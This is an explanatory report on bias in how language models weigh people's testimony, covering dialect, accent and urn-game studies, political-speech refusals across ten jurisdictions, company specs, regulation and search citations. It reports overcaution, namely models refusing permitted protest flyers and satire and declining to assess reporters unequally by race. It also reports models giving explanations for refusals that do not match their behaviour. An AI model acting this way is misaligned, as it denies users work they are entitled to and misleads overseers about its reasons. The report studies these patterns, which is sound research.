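A chatbot that searches the web may read a resident's post and a utility's notice together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dialect affects models' ratings more when texts are compared directly. Three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first rating each tweet alone and then both together.

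The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, *d* is 0.5, which counts as a medium effect. For DeepSeek-V3, *d* was about 52% larger on average when the researchers gave the model both tweets. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but the increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Labelling the dialects often widened the gaps further.

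These are the same tweet pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticise. They also give a model little to judge except wording, because both tweets in a pair say the same thing. In a dispute between a resident and a utility, the two would disagree about the facts, and a model could weigh their evidence instead of their grammar. Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by training one model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. For tweets rated alone, this narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others.

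Models can also change a speaker's words when they help her write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open-weight models the first half of a tweet in African American English and asked which of two endings fitted better, one in the dialect or one in standard English. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time. Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time in this test, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate sample. The preference for standard English was more common, and a model that has it might finish a resident's complaint, "Ain't nobody told us about the water", in the style of an official letter. Some people would want that and others would not, and the paper cites research in which Black users asked to be given the choice.

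The same team had the models label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Translating a tweet into standard English can alter its meaning, so the researchers also translated the standard version back into the dialect and kept only tweets whose two dialect versions got the same label. Four of the models gave the standard version a different label for 13 to 21% of these tweets. Llama 3.1 70B and a DeepSeek model did so for more than 40%, but these two also often labeled the two dialect versions differently, so part of their figure is probably noise. If a council used such labels to decide which complaints to read first, the order would depend partly on dialect.

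The researchers shifted the preference without retraining the models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal state when it read dialect and when it read standard English, and added this difference to its internal state as it ran. The models then chose the dialect ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often.

Sometimes a system fails to parse the question. Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, 720 questions, many of which software had rewritten in five varieties of English. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time. When the question left out "is" ("This jacket machine washable?"), as African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus searched for other products 69% of the time instead of answering. Prejudice about the customer is unlikely to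 explain this, and training on this one grammatical pattern might fix most of the problem.

### Accents and voices

Speech models that process sound directly, without first turning it into text, pick up more clues about the speaker. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (*The Voice Behind the Words*, 2026) used voice cloning to put the same questions to three such models in six English accents, and collected 2,880 replies. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Replies to the Eastern European female voice averaged 3.15, compared with 3.62 for the southern British female voice. The replies were equally polite across all six accents.

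The evidence for an accent effect is mixed. Across all the ratings, accent made no significant difference. But eighteen human judges, who picked the most and least helpful of four replies, rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than replies to American ones. Each combination of accent and gender came from a single speaker, so the cause could be something else about the speaker's voice. Transcription errors may also have contributed in one model, which made far more of them with the Eastern European accent than with the British one. When the researchers asked the models to name the speaker's accent, 95% of the answers were "Mainstream US English". A developer who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that the models could not treat accents differently.

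*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio models for gender bias, using 1,370 recordings of men and women speaking the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant". For occupations, the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically male term were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model read the same words as text with a man's or woman's name attached, the ratio was about 1.3. Three models showed no significant bias, and models that were poor at recognising a speaker's gender generally showed little.

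In a survey of 1,000 Americans for the same study, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred personal attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. If they did avoid it, the system would never receive their reports. This resembles testimonial smothering, although the respondents may have been more worried about privacy than about being misunderstood.

### Measuring belief with two urns

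A model can call a speaker uneducated or emotional and still believe her, so to measure belief, researchers need a report whose correct weight they know. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment for this purpose. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model is told the mix in each urn and sees one chip from an urn chosen at random. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour. She tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. It must estimate her reliability, *q*, from 0 to 1, and then work out which urn the chips came from.

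If a share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of those in the blue urn are blue, a report of "red" should multiply the odds of the red urn by

[(1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)] / [*p* − *q*(2*p* − 1)]

Suppose *p* is 0.75 and the model starts at even odds. If it estimates that the participant is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), it should put the chance of the red urn at 65%. If *q* is 1, it should say 75%. If *q* is 0.5, the chance stays at 50%, because someone who is right half the time about two colours is no more reliable than a coin toss. A model that answers exactly 0.5 is therefore not assessing her, since it treats her report as carrying no information.

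Declining was a separate choice, not just the most extreme form of distrust. Many answers were exactly 0.5, but no configuration had more than 1.4% of its answers between 0.5 and 0.6.

The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of ten configurations. Each configuration played 30 sessions with each of 22 descriptions of the participant, or 6,600 sessions in all. Some descriptions mentioned race, ethnicity or nationality, while others gave irrelevant details such as being left-handed. In the paper's opening example, with the same chips and reports throughout, a model declined 13% of the time when the participant had no description, 17% when he was described as a white elementary-school boy and 77% when he was described as a Black one.

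### The cost of declining, and why audits miss it

Let π be the share of sessions in which the model declines, and *d* its average trust in the sessions where it does assess the participant. Declined sessions count as 0.5, so average trust over all sessions is

(1 − π)*d* + π × 0.5 = *d* − π(*d* − 0.5)

The last term, which Arnold and colleagues call the invisibilization deficit, is the decline rate multiplied by the trust lost with each decline.

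The widest gap came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort. It declined 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess them, it gave the Black-described reporters slightly more trust, 0.85 against 0.81. The deficits are therefore

- Black-described: 0.46 × (0.85 − 0.5) ≈ 0.162
- white-described: 0.09 × (0.81 − 0.5) ≈ 0.027

Average trust was about 0.69 for reporters described as Black and 0.78 for those described as white. Both groups were right 80% of the time, so the credibility deficit, as the term was used for Flint, was 0.11 for those described as Black and 0.02 for those described as white. The results use unrounded rates.

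Auditors often drop refusals and non-answers before they compare groups. Here, they would then compare 0.85 with 0.81 and conclude that Luna slightly favours Black speakers. Comparing averages over all sessions does reveal a gap of 0.094, but this understates the 0.135 difference between the deficits, because the extra trust in assessed sessions offsets part of that difference.

The two effects can cancel out. Luna declined to assess a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white one 10% of the time, yet both received an average trust of 0.77. For the averages to match, trust in the Black professor must have been about 0.87 when Luna did assess him, compared with 0.80 for the white professor. Comparing only the averages would suggest equal treatment, but a Black professor whose report is ignored doesn't benefit from the extra trust the model gives to others.

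### Ten configurations, several patterns

For each of nine configurations, the table compares 150 sessions in which the reporter was described as Black with 150 in which the reporter was described as white. The last column is the difference in average trust, which is negative when reporters described as Black were trusted less.

| Configuration | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Deficit, Black | Deficit, white | Difference in average trust |
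|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 0.116 | 0.042 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.162 | 0.027 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.174 | 0.231 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 0.149 | 0.165 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.330 | 0.313 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 0.044 | 0.034 | +0.013 |
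| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.108 | 0.076 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | +0.050 |

Only Luna shows a clear gap against reporters described as Black. Terra's gap favors them, but at low effort it is only about two standard errors and could be chance. When Terra did assess a reporter, it trusted them almost completely, which is a credibility excess because the reporter is wrong one time in five. Haiku ignored about three-quarters of the reports from both groups, and Sonnet's differences were not statistically significant. Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions.

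The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, is missing from the table because a safety layer blocked more than half of its sessions before the model wrote anything. The layer blocked 66% of sessions in which the reporter was described as Black and 41% of those in which the reporter was described as white. This difference looks more like the effect of the guardrails that react to texts mentioning certain groups than a judgment about the reporter.

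With higher reasoning effort, Luna's gap widened from 21 to 37 points and Sonnet declined more reporters overall, but Terra declined fewer. These results only partly support Arnold and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning makes the problem worse. They also attribute the declines to alignment, the training that teaches models not to judge people by protected attributes such as race. That is plausible, but they had no untuned versions of these models to compare. Irrelevant details such as being tall or left-handed also raised the decline rate, so sensitivity to race can't be the whole explanation.

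Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a Black professor's honesty and gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant either, but that nothing "gives me reason to discount their word", and answered 0.9. Luna reasoned like a reductionist about testimony, requiring positive grounds for belief, while Opus reasoned like a non-reductionist, accepting a report unless there was reason to doubt it. Either policy could be fair if the model applied it to everyone, so these explanations alone don't settle whether the models were fair. But Luna applied the stricter policy five times as often to speakers described as Black as to those described as white.

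### A sensitivity to particular words

Luna mentioned the reporter's identity in 65% of its explanations for declining "Black" participants. It declined "Indigenous" participants 67% of the time, the highest rate for any single race or nationality word, but mentioned identity in only 3% of those explanations. In Spanish, its explanations never named *negro*, the translation of "Black", but 70% of those for declining *afrodescendiente* participants named that identity. The rules that the models cite therefore seem to apply to particular words rather than to groups of people.

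Haq and Saldías found a similar sensitivity to explicit labels. One of the two models they tested, Gemma 3, more often failed to complete short writing tasks when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. It failed less often when the instruction was in dialect. Most of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The other model never refused.

A developer who searched Luna's explanations for mentions of race would find most of the declines for "Black" but almost none of those for "Indigenous". They would find both by counting the declines for each description.

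### Instructions that backfired and scores that helped

Arnold and colleagues then tried the instructions a developer would probably try first. They warned Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". Its trust in the reporters it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but it declined to assess 72% of Black-described reporters (up from 34%) and 37% of white-described ones (up from 13%), which widened the gap between the groups from 21 to 35 points. Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline 63% to 93% of each group, including participants with no description, so it ignored identity at the expense of most of the evidence.

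What did help was scoring the model against the facts. The researchers extended the game to twelve rounds with the same reporter and scored the model's stated reliability each time:

score = 1 − (*q* − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.75 in either case. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, a model that always outputs 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84, but scores only 0.36 in a round where the report is false.

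A model that is never told which reports were true cannot learn that 0.8 is the better answer, so 0.5 is the safe choice. That may be why Luna did worse with scoring alone. At low effort, it declined 97 to 100% of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Terra and Sonnet also declined most reporters, while Haiku declined fewer than before and Opus did not change.

When the program also showed the model the reporter's chip after each round, Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Its updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2). The rule gives 1/2 before any reports and 10/13, or 0.77, after nine true reports out of eleven, whoever made them. Opus started higher, at 0.90 for the Black-described reporter and 0.82 for the white-described one, and came down as the false reports accumulated.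 By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested, according to the paper's abstract, or in all five, according to its results section.

The improvement takes time, though. The two OpenAI models and Sonnet declined 80 to 100% of reporters in the first round, before there was any record. Declining most reporters treats the groups more equally, but a resident who contacts a chatbot once, about one tap, doesn't benefit from an improvement that develops over twelve rounds.

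### From chips to patients, tenants and employees

The urn game leaves out much of what makes a real report believable. "My chip is red" contains no detail to check, whereas a patient can say when the pain began, what makes it worse and what the last doctor prescribed. The speaker in the game is also someone described in the prompt rather than the person typing it. And the model has to state a number, which a chatbot rarely does. If a chatbot ignored a tenant's account, it might just give general advice about damp, and nobody could tell from the answer that it had done so.

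Outside the game, a speaker's description can be relevant. A chatbot has reason to treat a seven-year-old's account of how many tablets he swallowed differently from a pharmacist's. The two would be equally good witnesses about coloured chips, so any difference in trust there is an error. In medicine or law, researchers would have to establish how reliable each speaker is on the matter before calling a difference an error.

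The closest test in realistic settings is *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). The researchers added the same new questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered whether a symptom needed medical attention, what rights a user had against an employer or another opponent, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, what salary to ask for, and what was true about politically charged topics. Two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered with yes, no or a number. Because the facts in the questions never changed, any systematic difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

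Both models' answers varied with the user's gender and ethnicity in all five areas, but no group did worse in every area. The models were generally more likely to tell non-white users than white users to seek medical help for the same symptom. They were less likely to give older people this advice. They were also less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender. On legal questions, Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than white users. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, with a maximum difference of a little over $400.

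These differences have several limits. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. Some users may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, so their writing style may not be the cause. Most of the Black users in the data set were from Africa, so the results provide little evidence about African American English. More importantly for testimony, the study measures the advice people receive, not how much weight the model gives their reports. A model that sends a patient to a doctor could be giving more weight to her report of a symptom, or less weight to her own account of how mild it is.

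A direct test, which none of the studies above ran, would use real first-person reports whose truth later became known, such as symptoms followed by a diagnosis or complaints of unpaid overtime followed by a payroll inspection. Researchers would change only the speaker's dialect or description, ask the model how likely the report was to be true, and count every non-answer as a result.

The scoring remedy also needs a reliable record of the truth. In the urn game, the program provides one by showing the chip. A blood test can provide one for some illnesses, but no comparable test exists for pain, and a workplace complaint may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. Sometimes the record comes from the institution that the speaker is complaining about. If a model in Flint had scored residents against the official water tests of early 2015, it would have given their reports less weight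 with every round, because flawed sampling contradicted what the residents correctly reported.

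## Political speech, company rules and government pressure

Companies and governments also deliberately shape chatbots' answers by writing rules for handling political disputes. These rules affect whether chatbots help people make complaints against the authorities.

### From a written rule to an answer

Several AI companies publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such a document affects a model's behaviour only once the company trains the model on it, typically through preference tuning, in which raters or another model score answers to test prompts against the rules. A rule such as "be balanced" therefore gets much of its practical meaning from the examples and the graders.

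Under OpenAI's "chain of command", the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A water utility can therefore stop its chatbot from writing a protest leaflet that the same model would write elsewhere.

Legal risk can affect any of these steps. A company worried about one country's defamation law could block certain answers for users in that country, as social media companies sometimes do with posts. If it trains the model to refuse instead, users everywhere get the refusal.

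### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company said its models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

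The revision probably changes little for political questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The February 2025 version already stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. By default, the model was to take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a disputed question, especially those backed by reliable evidence.

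Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to serve people across political divides, much as a judge or civil servant would. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also rules out false balance, so where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer.

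The two companies differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI warned against avoiding a topic, while Anthropic warns against volunteering an opinion, and a model can do as both ask by explaining the arguments over abortion in detail without taking a side. Both approaches depend on telling a contested question from a settled one, which was the difficulty in Flint. In March 2015, a model could have treated the safety of the water as a dispute and reported both sides, or it could have treated the official tests as clear evidence and wrongly told residents, without qualification, that the water was safe.

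Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their models for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political perspectives, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model graded the answers. Two Claude models treated the sides even-handedly in 94% and 95% of pairs, slightly behind Google's and xAI's models and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). A month earlier, OpenAI had reported results from about 500 prompts and estimated that fewer than one in ten thousand ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

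These tests mostly compare how models treat the American left and the American right. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still criticise one country's government more readily than another's.

### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for that kind of difference in March 2026. For the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent seven kinds of request, in English, to ten models from six companies. Two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or institution, and two concerned political violence.

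Each request named one of four targets: a particular leader, the leader's office, an institution such as the House of Lords, or the government as a whole. Five of the ten jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. With five repetitions, there were 10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5 = 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response.

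The researchers worked from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. They counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. Software sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but refusal rates varied widely between models.

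| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini are missing because the Board's text doesn't give their overall rates. For the ten models to average 34%, these two must have refused about two-thirds of the requests about restrictive countries. Google's two models are from the same generation, but only one has a gap, so a company's general policy can't be the whole explanation.

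The Board also reports an odds ratio of 8.63. The odds of refusal are refusals divided by answers, so the overall averages give odds of 14/86 and 34/66, a ratio of only 3.2. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between AI models, countries and targets. Averaging over AI models that never refuse and ones that usually do makes the ratio look smaller than it is for a typical model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the ratio is about 7.6. The 8.63 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.1, because there are only ten jurisdictions.

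Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has robust protections for speech, but the models refused 23.5% of requests about it, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions, and one of the restrictive countries had a lower rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the Taiwanese requests. (These averages come from a table that contradicts the Board's text for five models. Some row labels appear to have been switched, since switching them back reproduces the figures in the text. The averages are the same either way.)

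Requests for opinions showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of them for both groups of countries, and over 90% of the requests about violence. When they gave opinions, they more often answered that permissive governments deserved support, but also that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries and in 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive countries. A few talkative models produced most of these differences.

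People often make their testimony public through flyers, petitions and satire. A request for a flyer is not itself testimony, and refusing it doesn't imply that anyone is lying. Someone who cannot get help with a flyer about a Cambodian official can still write it herself, but a person with little English or campaigning experience will find that harder.

### What could explain the refusals

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It may be the training data. Text about the Thai king often mentions that insulting him is a crime, so a model could learn to connect criticism of him with danger or wrongdoing, even if no one at the company had thought about Thailand. Researchers could test this on open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek by comparing versions before and after preference tuning. Untuned models seldom refuse outright, so a fair test would give both versions the first half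 of a flyer and measure how critical their completions are. A gap already present before tuning must come from the data.

Legal caution is another possible explanation for the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when it refused to write a flyer about the Thai king, and all six companies tell their users to obey local law. But the law alone predicts refusals poorly. China, Thailand, Cambodia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia all enforce laws against criticizing their leaders, yet Llama 4 Maverick treated them differently. It refused every request for a flyer about Xi Jinping and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but wrote all five about Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and four of five about Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Taiwan doesn't enforce such laws, and the high refusal rate for flyers about its leader suggests that some models are cautious about anything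 that touches on China.

Researchers could run a cleaner test with an invented country, described identically in every prompt except that half mention a law against insulting the president. If that sentence raises the refusal rate, the model is reacting to the law itself, because it can't have learned anything about the country beforehand.

Concern for the user's safety may also explain some of the refusals. Every flyer request began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, and none mentioned Australia. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Bangkok, for example, and might be imprisoned for handing out the flyers. The Board worries that chatbots would be less helpful to demonstrators in Brisbane who oppose the Chinese government, but it didn't test that case. Moving the protest to Brisbane while keeping the same target would show how much of the gap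 comes from concern about local danger. That concern can't explain everything, because the limerick requests also led to refusals, though fewer than the flyers did, and they didn't mention a protest. Even where the danger is real, a model could explain it and leave the decision to the user, who may understand it better.

Some refusals cited a rule against attacking political leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan, saying it could not target specific leaders and adding: "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. If such a rule exists, the model applies it very unevenly. The Board warns that models' explanations are not a reliable guide to their behaviour, a problem that also affected GPT-5.6 Luna's reasons for ignoring speakers. If models did follow a rule about leaders,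 they should refuse requests about "Xi Jinping" more often than requests about "the Chinese government". The Board collected the data for this comparison but has not analysed them.

The companies could answer some of these questions directly. The Board recommends that they disclose government requests that affect their models' output, and tell users when a legal restriction has caused a refusal, naming the country and the restriction. A company can do this for restrictions it chose, but it would first have to discover the ones its models picked up from training data.

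### China's content rules

China regulates chatbot answers openly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity. A technical standard from 2024 specifies how to test for this. A service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. To comply, developers therefore need a model that answers many political questions acceptably, rather than one that refuses them all.

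The two DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's study almost never refused to give an opinion. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of its 56. Grok 4 Fast was favourable to them in 2% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3%. R1 doesn't simply defer to governments, since it was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time. The researchers ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud with the extra filters off, so the tilt is in the models themselves and remains wherever people install them.

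The results don't prove that the rules caused the tilt. DeepSeek may have trained on more Chinese text than its American rivals, and state-coordinated news in training data can make a model favourable to the government even without chatbot regulation. China's rules also don't explain the wider pattern of refusals, since DeepSeek's models refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

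### Neutrality as US policy

The US government has presented its demands as protection against bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into these models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order covers only federal purchases, so a company may still sell a different model to everybody else, though maintaining two versions costs money.

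The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed something broader. In July 2026 it published FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment, after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land (2026). Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, sets out the argument:

- AI companies lead people to expect answers that are as accurate and objective as the technology allows.
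- A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without saying so, defeats that expectation.
- Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so undisclosed steering may be illegal.

The Commission's examples of deception include changing answers to advance an ideology, to satisfy political or public pressure, or to avoid liability under a state law. It singles out a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. Complying with a state law would not be a defence, and the Commission suggests that federal law may override state laws that require what it considers deception. Factual errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception.

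A company can protect itself through disclosure, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. In a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the Commission says companies would have to make clear that they are prioritising objectives consumers would not expect.

The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The law firm BCLP points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency gives, so even a final version would have limited legal force. Companies would still read it as a warning about whom the Commission might investigate.

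### The argument over neutrality rules

There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because users cannot inspect a model's training, and a chatbot that quietly favours one side can influence far more people than a newspaper whose politics everyone knows. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises other parts of the proposal but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions "deserve to know" when it pursues objectives they would not expect. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, because Americans increasingly get their information through them. As written, the proposal would also apply to a company that secretly softened its chatbot's answers to please a government, including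 the American one.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what a neutral answer is before anyone can detect a departure from it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Cato Institute agrees with the Commission that state AI laws raise free speech problems but, for similar reasons, urges it to show restraint with its own powers. The Consumer Federation of America considers the neutrality a pretence. Its *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) calls for the proposal's complete withdrawal and accuses the Commission of aligning itself "with a political agenda".

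The choice of baseline matters most for discrimination. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the Commission's view that companies may be breaking the law if they train chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the Commission wrongly assumes any correction of bias makes a system less accurate.

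The urn experiment supports the Center on this point. Luna ignored reporters described as Black far more often than equally reliable ones described as white, so training it to treat them alike would make its estimates more accurate. Other corrections could make answers less accurate, such as training a model to give equal figures for two groups whose rates of an illness differ. Any general presumption about whether corrections distort the truth will sometimes be wrong, so the effect of each one needs to be measured.

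The executive order has a similar problem. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among its concepts. In 2017 the Michigan Civil Rights Commission, a state body, concluded that systemic racism had helped to cause the Flint water crisis. The order does not forbid a chatbot from reporting that conclusion and attributing it to the commission without endorsing it. But a company worried about losing a federal contract might train its model to avoid the term. The model's answers would then omit a term that some residents use to explain what happened to them. This is close to hermeneutical injustice, except that the concept exists and the model has learned not to use it.

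Requiring disclosure is less intrusive than defining neutrality, because the government doesn't have to decide which account is correct. Disclosure works best for deliberate decisions, such as a rule about heads of state or a change made at a ministry's request. Much of the unequal treatment of testimony is structural bias that companies never set as an objective, so they have no decision to disclose. To inform users about this bias, a company would have to test its models as the Oversight Board did and publish the results.

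## Which sources search-based answers use

When a chatbot searches the web, its answers depend on the pages the search returns, as well as on its training and its company's rules. A resident's account may be online and still not affect the answer, because the system never fetched it or fetched it and relied on something else. A system reads a page when it passes the text to the model, uses the page when something from it reaches the answer, and credits the page when the answer names or links to it. A system can use a page without crediting it, and it can also credit a page that contributed nothing to the answer.

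### From a question to a few citations

If someone asks why a town's tap water is orange, the system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages and ranks them. The model then selects what to use, merges it into an answer and adds citations.

Most researchers see only the finished answer, but Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, could also see the earlier steps because OpenAI's programming interface returns the queries and the list of pages. They repeatedly sent it 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. The model wrote about four queries per question and kept only 43% of the question's words. In 28% of the queries, it added a brand the user had not mentioned. If it treated the water question similarly, it might search for the local utility by name, and this first step could miss a resident's post that never names the utility. The queries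 also changed every time. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages, so a post that informs one user's answer may be missing from the next user's.

The search returned 26 pages per question on average, and the model cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Reading order explains part of this gap. When the researchers showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when that source came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

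The search often returned Reddit threads, where customers discuss their own service, but the odds of a thread being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank. If an ordinary page had a 44% chance of being cited, a Reddit thread in the same position would have about a 19% chance. Over 90 days of collected answers, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations, so whether a reader hears from customers or from the company depends heavily on the chatbot. Chen and Koudas tested only commercial questions and the AI companies' smaller models, and the rates may differ for questions about health or water.

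### How concentrated the citations are

Researchers often measure source concentration, the degree to which citations go to a few outlets, with the Gini index. If *n* sites receive *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ citations, the index is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)

Suppose four sites receive 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations. Three pairs of sites differ by 6, and the formula counts each pair twice, so *G* = 36 / (2 × 4 × 10) = 0.45. The index is 0 when all sites receive equal shares and approaches 1 when one site out of very many receives almost all the citations.

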